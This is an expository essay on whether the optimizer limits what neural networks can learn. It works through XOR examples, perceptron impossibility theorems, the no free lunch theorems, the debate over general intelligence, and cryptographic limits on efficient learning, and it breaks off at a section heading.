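# Does the Optimizer Determine What a Trained System Can Achieve? Impossibility Theorems and the Limits of Learning

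## What a network can represent, what it can learn, and what an impossibility theorem says

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It uses these weights to compute an output from an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the opening words of a sentence. Engineers start with more or less random weights and run a program that changes them a little at a time, so that the network's outputs on a collection of examples get closer to the outputs they want. The rule that determines each change is called the optimizer.

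How much the choice of optimizer matters is an old question. A better optimizer may only reach the same result sooner, or it may learn functions that another optimizer cannot, even though the network could compute them with the right weights. Mathematicians have also proved that no learning method of a given kind can learn certain functions, and people who argue for limits on AI often rely on these impossibility theorems, also called no-go theorems.

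### One training step

A very small network might be a single unit with two weights, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.2, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On the input (1, 2) it gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.9. The loss measures how wrong the output is, here as half the squared error, ½ × 0.9² = 0.405. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. For this unit each slope is minus the error times the matching input, so the gradient is (−0.9, −1.8). Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight its slope times a constant called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are 0.59 and −0.02, the output rises to 0.55, and the loss falls to about 0.10.

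Real training has many examples, and somebody must choose how many to use in each step. The examples used in one step are called a batch. A second example, with input (1, 0) and right answer 0, has gradient (0.5, 0) at the original weights. Averaging the two examples' gradients gives (−0.2, −0.9), so the step now ends at weights 0.52 and −0.11. Gradient descent (GD) in the strict sense averages over all the data, or over very large batches; stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one example or a small batch at a time. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), the report that made gradient training of layered networks popular, treated the difference as negligible when the learning rate is small. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proved that under certain conditions the difference determines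 what a network can learn.

Other optimizers use the same gradient differently. Adam divides each slope by a running estimate of its usual size. So on the first example, its first step from the original weights would move both weights by 0.1, to 0.6 and −0.1, although one slope is twice the other. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update across the directions of that matrix.

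### The optimizer and the training procedure

In the narrow sense, an optimizer only turns gradients into weight changes. The outcome of a training run also depends on the starting weights, the batch size, the numerical precision, the objective (the quantity the loss measures), and the data and their order. Together with the optimizer, these make up the training procedure.

Claims about "the optimizer" are often claims about the whole training procedure. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of optimizer affects which solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there, and uses "optimizer (or learning algorithm)" as a single term. One of its examples is that large networks tend to end up with small weights. Large networks have so many solutions that gradient descent is likely to find one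 near its starting point. The paper states that the weights must also start small for this to produce small weights, so the tendency depends on the starting weights as well as the optimizer.

### Three sources of error

A trained network can get a function wrong because no setting of its weights computes that function (approximation error), because the data do not determine the function (estimation error), or because training does not find the right weights (optimization error). The XOR ("exclusive or") function illustrates all three. It takes two bits and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

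A linear threshold unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. No choice of weights and threshold makes it compute XOR. XOR is 0 on (0, 0), so θ must be at least 0. XOR is 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. Their sum then exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit outputs 1 on (1, 1), where XOR is 0. This is a limit on expressivity, the set of functions a network can compute under some setting of its weights.

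One extra unit between input and output removes the limit. In Rumelhart and colleagues' solution, this hidden unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5.

| Input | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
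|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the network can compute XOR but the training data leave out the case (1, 1). XOR and ordinary "or" both fit the three remaining cases and differ only on the missing one, where "or" gives 1 instead of 0. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its preference among functions that fit the data equally well. A better search for low loss doesn't help, because both functions have a loss of zero.

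To illustrate the optimization error, we can restore the missing case and use a network in which two hidden units each receive both inputs, while the output unit receives only the hidden units. This network can compute XOR if one hidden unit detects "at least one bit on", the other detects "both on", and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. But if the two hidden units start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, their slopes are also identical, and SGD, Adam and Muon all change them by identical amounts. In exact arithmetic, the two units therefore stay identical throughout training. Together they are equivalent to one unit, so the output can only rise or only fall with a single weighted sum, and the contradiction above applies again. Training never reaches the weights that compute XOR because of where it started, and the standard remedy is to draw the starting weights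 at random.

The kind of unit also affects what a network can learn. Rumelhart and colleagues could not train hard threshold units by gradients, because the slope of a threshold function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. They replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, which provided a usable gradient and let the networks compute much the same functions as before.

The change there was in learnability, which is whether a given procedure finds a good approximation to the target with feasible amounts of data and computation. Pascanu and colleagues say the optimizer changes a network's "effective expressivity", meaning the functions that training can reach. In the strict sense, the architecture alone determines expressivity, so the optimizer cannot change it.

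For large networks in general, two of the three errors look manageable in theory. Abbe and Sandon summarize the position in terms of polynomial time, a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem size, which is the usual formal criterion for "feasible". Networks of polynomial size can express anything that a computer can compute in polynomial time. The number of examples they need to reach a given accuracy, called their sample complexity, also grows only polynomially with network size. For the third error, optimization, no known efficient method has a general guarantee.

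### The four parts of a no-go theorem

An impossibility theorem proves that no method in a given class can meet a given goal on a given class of problems with given resources. Applying one to a real system requires checking that the system matches the theorem on all four conditions. If it differs on even one, the theorem does not settle whether the system can meet the goal, though it may still be suggestive.

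The negative theorem of Abbe and Sandon is a good specimen because it spells out all four. The methods are networks of polynomial size, with any layout and any starting weights, trained by GD on full gradients or large batches with a little random noise added to each gradient. The problems are families of functions with low "cross-predictability". For functions F and F′ drawn at random from the family, with outputs of +1 or −1, this quantity is

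CP = E over F, F′ of ( E over X of F(X)·F′(X) )²,

where E stands for an average and X for a random input. It is close to zero when knowing one member of the family helps hardly at all in predicting another. The standard of success is very low: the trained network need only beat a coin flip by some fixed margin on fresh inputs, for a typical member of the family. The resources are a polynomial number of steps, with gradients of polynomially bounded size. Under those terms GD fails. The best-known victims are the parity functions, which say whether an odd or even number of bits in a chosen subset of the input are 1.

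The same paper proves that SGD, taking one example per step, can learn any family of functions that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples. The negative theorem covers only certain training methods, and citing it as a limit on neural networks in general would ignore this result. The positive theorem can also be overstated, since it depends on starting weights built specially so that training imitates another algorithm. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to train that way.

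### What *Perceptrons* proved

The most famous impossibility results about neural networks are much older. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) analysed a class of machines named after devices that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced about a decade earlier. Their perceptron first computes a fixed set of yes-or-no features φ of a figure X, called partial predicates. It then adds them up with adjustable weights and answers yes if the sum Σ α_φ φ(X) exceeds a threshold. The theorems concern restricted families of partial predicates, because without restrictions one of the predicates could be the answer itself and there would be no limits to prove.

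One restriction is that each partial predicate may depend only on points within a small circle whose diameter is fixed in advance. Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron restricted in this way can tell whether a figure is connected (all in one piece). Their argument uses four figures, each made of three long parallel bars and two short links. One link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar at the left end, and the other does the same at the right end. The figure is connected if the links go to different bars. If both go to the same bar, the remaining bar is separate from the other two.

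When both links are up, the figure is disconnected, so the sum must not exceed the threshold. Moving only the left link down connects the figure, so the change at the left end must raise the sum above the threshold. The same is true of moving only the right link down. The bars are much longer than the circles, so no partial predicate covers both ends, and when both links move down, each end changes the sum by the same amount as it did alone. The sum therefore rises by both amounts, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in XOR, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two bits.

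The other main restriction is on order, the largest number of points on which any partial predicate depends. The book proves that a perceptron that decides whether an odd number of its n points are on must have order n, meaning that at least one partial predicate depends on every point. A yes-or-no feature of k points is a polynomial of degree at most k in their values (0 or 1), and so is a weighted sum of such features. Averaging this sum over every reordering of the points keeps it on the correct side of the threshold, because reordering does not change parity. The average depends only on t, the number of points that are on, and is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. As t goes from 0 to n, the correct answer flips n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

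XOR is parity for two points and has order two, so a perceptron in the book's sense computes it easily if it has a partial predicate for "both on". Order becomes a problem when it grows with the size of the picture. According to Minsky and Papert, for connectedness on a 100 by 100 grid, each partial predicate must depend on many hundreds of points, which defeats the purpose of combining simple local evidence.

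These theorems hold for any amount of training time or data, because they cover every possible choice of weights, however the weights are found. But a perceptron succeeds under these theorems only if it is right on every figure. The proofs do not establish how often a restricted perceptron would be right on the figures it is likely to encounter.

### What the book conjectured, and how people read it

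Little of this carries over to networks with several trained layers. The limit on order does if every hidden unit has at most k inputs, because L layers of such units yield features that depend on at most k^L points, and the whole network is still a perceptron of limited order. Without that restriction the limit disappears, and as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge, Minsky and Papert knew that enough hidden units can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. In 1969 nobody had a training rule for hidden units with a guarantee like that of the perceptron rule, which always finds suitable weights for the final sum if such weights exist. In the book's last chapter, Minsky and Papert offered the intuitive judgment, without a theorem, that the extension to many layers would prove "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem.

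Many readers took the conjecture and the theorems together as a proof that neural networks had failed. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, replied that the book had shown much less. He blamed the habit in AI of looking for one universal mechanism, which led readers to treat a study of what one kind of machine is good for as a verdict on the whole approach. He also admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, and he still expected networks to cope badly with problems of realistic size. Much of the early scepticism about training was a worry about local minima, points where every small change makes the loss worse. Pascanu and colleagues, with several more decades of evidence, call that early scepticism misplaced for sufficiently large networks.

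Yet they too describe the book as a critique of "the limitations of perceptrons to learn the XOR problem", and "learn" is the wrong word. The limitation is one of expressivity. No weights let a single threshold unit compute XOR, so no optimizer or quantity of data could have helped. Minsky and Papert remark that their connectedness proof is "concerned neither with 'learning' nor with probability theory". They do discuss learning elsewhere in the book, chiefly to complain that a guarantee of eventual success is of little use when the time needed can grow faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. For XOR, learning becomes the issue only once a hidden layer is added and correct weights exist. In the 1980s experiment that Papert discusses, a network with a hidden layer did learn XOR, after 2,232 presentations, each showing one of the four cases. He thought this slow, and wanted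 a theory of tasks that would explain the number.

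## The no free lunch theorems and the argument against general intelligence

XOR and ordinary "or" differ only on the input (1, 1), so when the training data leave out that case, only a network's inductive bias can favour one over the other. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a theorem that extends this observation to every learning algorithm. When every possible true function from inputs to labels is given equal weight, all learners have the same average error on inputs they have not seen. A year later Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about optimization. Some AI researchers cite these original no free lunch theorems as proof that general intelligence is impossible.

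### Sixteen targets

Two bits make four possible inputs, and a target assigns each input a label of 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 targets. Suppose a learner is given the correct labels of (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and must predict the label of (1, 1). There are eight possible combinations of the three given labels, and each fits two targets, one that labels (1, 1) as 0 and one that labels it as 1.

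| Labels seen, in that order | Target with 0 on (1, 1) | Target with 1 on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | and |
| 0, 0, 1 | first but not second | first bit |
| 0, 1, 0 | second but not first | second bit |
| 0, 1, 1 | XOR | or |
| 1, 0, 0 | neither | both bits equal |
| 1, 0, 1 | not second | first, or not second |
| 1, 1, 0 | not first | second, or not first |
| 1, 1, 1 | not both | always 1 |

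The two targets in each row produce identical training data, so the learner has to treat them alike, and any answer it gives is right for one and wrong for the other. However it uses the three labels, it is right for eight of the sixteen targets, an average of 50%. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs seen, k^(n−m) targets fit the data, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of those have a given label at a given unseen input.

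The learners have the same distribution of scores, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts whether breakfast will be tasty on each of three mornings, based on the earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule is right all three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in another three, and never in the remaining one.

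Wolpert's theorem covers random as well as fixed targets, but the idea is the same. In the notation of Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020),

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

for any training data d and any two learners A and B, where Φ is the error on inputs outside the training data. The equation holds for a simple count of mistakes, though not for every way of scoring errors. His favourite illustration is cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data and choosing whichever candidate method predicts that part best. "Anti-cross-validation" chooses the method that predicts it worst. On the uniform average the two are equally good.

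### The version for optimization

In Wolpert and Macready's setting, an algorithm looks for a low value of an unknown function f by evaluating it at one point after another, never at the same point twice. Let Φ be any measure of success that depends only on the values found. The theorem is that the sum over all functions f of

E(Φ | f, m, A)

is the same for every search algorithm A after m evaluations. Whatever values the search has found so far, equally many functions take each possible value at any point it might try next, so the choice of that point makes no difference on average. Summed over all functions, a method that always moves uphill finds low values just as well as one that moves downhill.

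SGD, Adam and Muon can differ in how well they train networks despite the no free lunch theorem, because the theorem covers all functions and a neural network's loss is a very unusual one. Nearby settings of the weights usually have similar losses, which is why following a slope works. Across all functions, the value at one point carries no information about the value next to it, so a slope would be useless.

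### For every learner, a target that defeats it

Textbooks usually give a different theorem. The best-known version is in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), and *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a proof that a computer can check line by line. The theorem applies to any learner that predicts yes-or-no labels, and to any number of training examples smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For each such learner and number of examples, there is a distribution of labelled inputs on which some function makes no errors, but the learner, with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of its training examples, has an error rate above 1/8.

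*Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2024), a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof. It takes 2m equally likely inputs and labels each by a fair coin flip. The m training examples cover at most half of these inputs, so a randomly drawn test input is new to the learner with probability at least 1/2. On a new input the learner is wrong half the time, as in the table, so its expected error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This is an average over all possible labellings, so at least one labelling must give the learner an expected error of 1/4 or more.

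The 1/7 and 1/8 come from turning an expected error into a probability. Suppose the error exceeded 1/8 with probability less than 1/7. Even if the learner got everything wrong in those cases and had an error of exactly 1/8 in the rest, its expected error would be less than 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, which contradicts the previous step.

The two theorems differ in their quantifiers. In Wolpert's, every pair of learners performs equally well on average over all targets. In the textbook theorem, for every learner and every sample size, there exists a target on which the learner does badly. The proof uses coin flips only to show that such a target exists, so the theorem needs no assumption about which targets are common. But it proves less than Wolpert's. The bad target depends on both the learner and the sample size, and Sutherland points out that there may be no single target on which a learner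 keeps failing as its data grow. The theorem also doesn't make all learners equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot on predicting sequences, in which every learner has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in other cases too, so no learner is best.

Realistic samples meet the theorem's condition on size. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values, and nobody will ever collect half of them. A learner avoids the theorem by ruling out some functions in advance. Sutherland measures how much a class of functions rules out by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. A single threshold unit with two inputs has a VC dimension of three. It can label three corners of a square in every possible way, but it cannot label all four according to XOR. If the sample is no larger than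 half the VC dimension, the class contains a target on which the learner fails. With a larger sample of size m, the learner's error on some target in the class still exceeds (d − 1)/(32m) with probability greater than 1/100, where d is the VC dimension. But this bound shrinks as m grows, and a learner that picks the member of the class with the fewest training errors comes close to matching it.

Ruling out targets breaks the tie even in the table. If we remove XOR and "both bits equal", the two functions that a threshold unit cannot compute, two rows contain only one target each, and the learner can get both right. In each of the other six rows, it is still right for one of the two targets, so it is right for 8 of the 14 remaining targets, or 57%.

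Knowledge about the inputs can also help. The proof uses data spread evenly over many inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) observes that the original theorem no longer applies if the data have low Rényi entropy, meaning that a few inputs carry most of the probability, and gives a version for that case.

### What the uniform average assumes

Giving every target equal weight amounts to labelling each input by a coin flip, so the labels already seen have no connection with the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report an early criticism by Rao and colleagues (1995), who described this as a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". If so, it is no surprise that all learners do equally well, because there is nothing to learn. George Boole made the same point in 1854 about drawing balls from a bag. If each ball is equally likely to be black or white, the balls drawn so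 far don't help predict the next.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how noisy these targets are. The complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. There are few short programs, so at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length have a program at least k bits shorter than the string. Among targets that give yes-or-no labels to a million inputs, fewer than one in 10²⁹ has a description even 100 bits shorter than the million-bit list of its labels. The rest have practically no pattern that a learner could exploit.

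Wolpert doesn't think the world is like this. In 2020 he wrote that the theorems "in no sense" advocate a uniform distribution, which serves as a tool for comparing algorithms. What matters to him is a more general formula, in which the probability that a search algorithm reaches a given level of performance is

Σ_f P(f) · D(f),

where P(f) is the probability that the world presents problem f, and D(f) is the probability that the algorithm reaches that level on f. An algorithm does well if it is strong on the problems that come up often. It isn't enough, he argues, to observe that P is not uniform, because a non-uniform P could equally well favour some other algorithm. He also proves that the algorithms tie again if one averages over all possible distributions P.

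Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this doesn't solve the problem, because nothing justifies giving equal weight to every distribution either. Wolpert's 1996 paper put the burden of proof on whoever uses a particular learner, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it on Wolpert, because the claim that all learners are equivalent depends on his choice of weights. They seem right about that claim. But Wolpert's more modest point still holds, that anyone who says a learner will work on new problems needs some reason to think the problems suit it.

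### Hume's problem of induction

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that the past success of certain methods cannot provide such a reason, because the argument would be circular. The fact that the sun has risen every day does not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow, and trusting such inferences because they have been reliable in the past is another inference of the same kind.

Ebtekar and colleagues show how little the data alone determine. Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Almost anyone would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 also fits all three points, and it gives f(0) = 9. The usual advice is to choose from a small class of functions. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a class of only 361 functions, but so do the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which include the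 odd-looking alternative. The mathematics of small classes applies equally to both, although the second class looks rigged.

Learning from earlier problems which bias works best does not avoid this limit, because it is itself a learning problem. If each whole problem is treated as an input and its solution as the label, the same counting argument applies. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. An infinite population of creatures each computes some function on the numbers 0 to 18, and a creature survives the day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, then after three days of selection the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can strengthen a bias in the starting population but cannot create one. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the same argument about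 statistical practice, that a formal procedure for deciding whether an analysis rests on adequate assumptions must rest on assumptions of its own.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the demand for a universal justification is misplaced. The theorems concern "data-only" learners, which turn data into a conclusion with no other input. Many standard methods also take a model, the class of functions that the user considers plausible for the problem. One can fairly ask such a method to do nearly as well as the best function in whatever model the user supplies, and learning theory proves that many methods do. On this view, cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation, even though neither is guaranteed to find a good function when the model contains none.

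Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind usually count errors on all inputs, including those in the training data, and that they hold the target fixed while averaging over training sets, although in practice people know the data and not the target. Still, the guarantees do not conflict with his theorem. A typical guarantee limits the gap between the error on training data and the error on fresh data when the model is small. If labels were coin flips, that gap would still be small, but both errors would be close to one half, because nearly every function would be wrong about half the time. Users can judge from the guarantee how far to trust their training results, but whether those results will be any good depends on how well the model matches the world, which Hume's argument leaves open.

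Ebtekar and colleagues want a more general answer, and they start from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that predicts with a mixture of all possible programs, giving shorter ones more weight. It does as well as any predictor a computer could run, up to a penalty that depends on the length of that predictor's program. No computer can carry it out exactly. It also depends on the programming language, since a function that takes one line in one language may take a thousand in another. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore count a program as short if it is short for someone who can already use all the information available at the time. They prove that another predictor can beat this version only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data.

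In 2020 Wolpert dismissed an earlier attempt along these lines as the choice of one particular prior. Ebtekar and colleagues do not deny that they choose a bias. They defend it on the practical ground that nobody can use a method they have no access to, so doing worse than such a method is no cause for regret. I think this is a reason to choose the bias, but it does not prove that it will work well in the future.

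### Compressible data and one learner for many domains

Whether real problems share enough structure for one learner to handle many of them is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that they do. Their first step is a no free lunch theorem of their own, which holds for noise. Suppose n data points have random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average loss on those points of at least

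ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c),

where ln C is the loss from giving every class equal probability, K(p) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the classifier, and c is a small constant. With enough data the second term vanishes, so no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than guessing. The only way to fit noise is to memorize it.

Real labels can often be compressed. One way is to store a classifier that predicts them better than chance, along with corrections for its errors. Goldblum and colleagues did this with networks trained on tables of data and on two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On most of the tables and both sets of photographs, the compressed labels took up far less space than the originals, even counting the network itself, which would almost never happen with random labels.

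They then tested convolutional networks on data unsuited to them. These networks were designed for photographs and have a built-in bias towards patterns among neighbouring pixels. The researchers turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images with one pixel for each column, so that neighbouring pixels had no particular relation to each other. The networks still predicted well. A bound on their error, calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed, accounted for most of this success. A general bias towards simple functions was apparently enough, even though the networks were designed for spatial patterns that the data lacked.

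Other experiments tested for the same preference in language models. The researchers generated number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to them. This probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly than smaller ones. Because GPT-3 might have learned this preference from human text, the researchers also generated sequences with untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights. These too produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than coin flips would.

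Theory and experience often suggest using a small model when data is scarce and a large one when it is plentiful. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a larger one, ViT-B/16, and added a penalty for relying on the larger one. The combination did well both on the small CIFAR datasets, where GoogLeNet is stronger, and on the much larger ImageNet, where ViT-B/16 is stronger. They also calculated that if 20,000 held-back examples are used to choose among 100 million models, the chosen model's error on new data will, with 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. Such automatic selection replaces much of the human judgment that people often think the theorems require.

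These results are good evidence against the idea that every domain needs its own learner. They are weaker evidence about problems in general, because the datasets are ones that people thought worth collecting, and the formulas came from a small language that the researchers chose. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the preference for simple solutions more to the architecture than to the optimizer, and they accept that transformers, the networks behind language models, are limited by the fixed amount of computation they spend on each input. But they go too far when they say that the no free lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of inductive bias. They explain that one learner can serve many domains because its bias matches the data, and Wolpert's formula requires the same match.

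### Does the theorem rule out general intelligence?

Blake Richards, who works on neuroscience and machine learning at McGill University, gave a careful version of the argument in an interview. He argued that no learning algorithm outperforms all others on all tasks, so any algorithm must be bad at some things or mediocre at everything. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that is good at literally anything, then it is mathematically impossible. But Richards conceded that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody would want done, and that no such proof exists for the tasks people care about. He accepted that human-level generality is possible, since humans have it, and did not rule out a somewhat higher level.

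His doubts about a single system that could fold proteins, manage traffic and chat about a grandmother's visit rested on evidence instead. Language models transferred well to related tasks, but nobody had convincingly shown transfer to everything. He read the results for Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model trained on many kinds of task, as showing that training within a domain transferred better than training across all of them. But for a fixed amount of training, data closer to the task should help more, whether or not a broad system is possible.

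The part of Richards's argument that does use the theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a learner can be good at useful tasks with almost no loss of accuracy on the rest. Suppose a learner is perfect on one target in a million. Its uniform average is still 50% if its accuracy on the other targets is 49.99995%, and nearly all of those targets are noise. A system could therefore be excellent at every task anyone has ever cared about and still satisfy the theorem. For example, the theorem applies to both humans and chimpanzees, yet humans are better at everything on Richards's list.

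*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses the theorem more cautiously, to argue that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies which tasks count and how often they occur. That does follow, but it leaves open how wide a range of tasks one system could cover.

The argument reached a larger audience in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". According to The Decoder's report, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and only feels general. People are poor at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, in practice,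 the no free lunch theorem means any finite system must specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he wrote that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that both brains and AI foundation models come close to this.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, present his side of the argument at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They reply that even if the brain could in principle compute anything, a person has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People don't notice the rest because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They conclude that any definition of AGI that covers everything computable sets an unreachable goal. They cite the no free lunch theorem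 in support and restate it in terms of energy, arguing that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

The energy argument is separate from the theorem, which holds even for learners with unlimited energy. It also rests on the assumption that every task needs its own share of energy. If tasks have structure in common, as Goldblum and colleagues found, learning one can reduce the energy needed to learn another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that training on several tasks at once can worsen performance when the tasks conflict. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the system, and can't be predicted from the theorem.

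Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines also has a gap. He was making a claim about learning, but a Turing machine's ability to run any program is a fact about expressivity. No computable learner can learn to predict every computable sequence of bits. For any such learner, consider the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the learner predicts. Anyone who can run the learner can compute this sequence, yet the learner gets every bit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. A teacher could give the learner a program for the sequence, but then the teacher would have done the hard work of finding it.

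What people have learned is better evidence for Hassabis's view. He points out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. A bias that evolved for one set of problems turned out to suit many others. Goldfeder and colleagues would answer that these are all still human problems, which are a small fraction of all possible problems. Both claims can be true, and the second doesn't prevent us from building a machine with the same breadth as humans or more.

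Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. They object to calling this "general" and expect it to come from a collection of specialists. For example, they think an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either. But they allow an exception for a system that develops specialized parts and sends each task to the right one, which a single trained network can do.

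## Problems that no efficient training method can solve

Almost all the targets in the no free lunch theorems are noise with no short description. Cryptography gives strong reasons to think that efficient learners also fail on some targets that do have short descriptions. A good cipher is a short program whose output looks like noise to anyone without the key, and an efficient learner that could predict this output from examples would break the cipher.

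### Functions that pass for random

Alan Turing once described a small program he had set up on a computer in Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) defined this kind of unpredictability exactly in *How to Construct Random Functions*.

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions F_s, one for each n-bit secret key s, that meets two conditions. Anyone with the key can compute F_s(x) quickly. But no polynomial-time test can tell F_s, for a randomly chosen key, from a function whose outputs all come from coin flips, even if the test chooses which inputs to try. The second condition is hard to meet because the family is so small. There are 2¹²⁸ keys of 128 bits, but 2 to the power 128 × 2¹²⁸ functions from 128-bit strings to 128-bit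 strings.

Goldreich and colleagues build such a family from a generator, a program that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that look random. Course slides from MIT draw the method as a tree. To compute F_s(x), one runs the generator on the key s and keeps the left half of the output if the first bit of x is 0, or the right half if it is 1. One then runs the generator on that half, uses the second bit of x to choose the next half, and continues through the remaining bits. For x = 101, the path runs right, left, right. A 128-bit input takes only 128 runs of the generator, although the tree has 2¹²⁸ endpoints.

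### From a learner to a codebreaker

Suppose that a learner sees examples of F_s with one-bit outputs and then predicts its value on new inputs with 60% accuracy. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, explain how to turn any such learner into a test of the forbidden kind. The test receives a sealed box that contains either F_s or a truly random function, and proceeds as follows:

1. Feed random inputs to the box, record the outputs, and train the learner on these examples.
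2. Choose 1,000 new inputs, write down the learner's predictions, and compare them with the outputs of the box.
3. If at least 550 predictions are right, conclude that the box contains F_s. Otherwise conclude that it contains a random function.

If the function is random, every new output is an independent coin flip, as in Wolpert's theorem, so any learner gets about 500 right. If the box contains F_s, the learner gets about 600 right. In either case, the test is wrong less than once in a thousand. A learner with a smaller advantage over guessing needs more test inputs, but the number stays polynomial unless the advantage shrinks faster than one over every polynomial in n. An efficient learner with a usable advantage would therefore give an efficient test, which the definition rules out.

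Goldreich and colleagues prove the stronger result that even a learner shown the correct value at a new input alongside a random number cannot tell which is which much better than by guessing.

The examples already contain enough information to identify the key, so more data would not help. Each one-bit output rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so a little over 128 examples normally leave only the right 128-bit key. A learner with unlimited time could find it by trying every possible key. At a billion billion keys per second, the search would take about ten trillion years.

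Neural networks can express some functions that they cannot learn efficiently. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) states that a network of threshold units can compute anything a program can compute in T steps, with a depth proportional to T and a number of units proportional to T². The proof turns the program into a circuit of logic gates and builds each gate from a few units. A network of polynomial size can therefore compute a pseudorandom function, with the key built into its weights. But SGD, Adam and Muon cannot find those weights, or any others that predict the function, in a polynomial number of steps if the starting weights contain no information about the key.

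### Learning as eavesdropping

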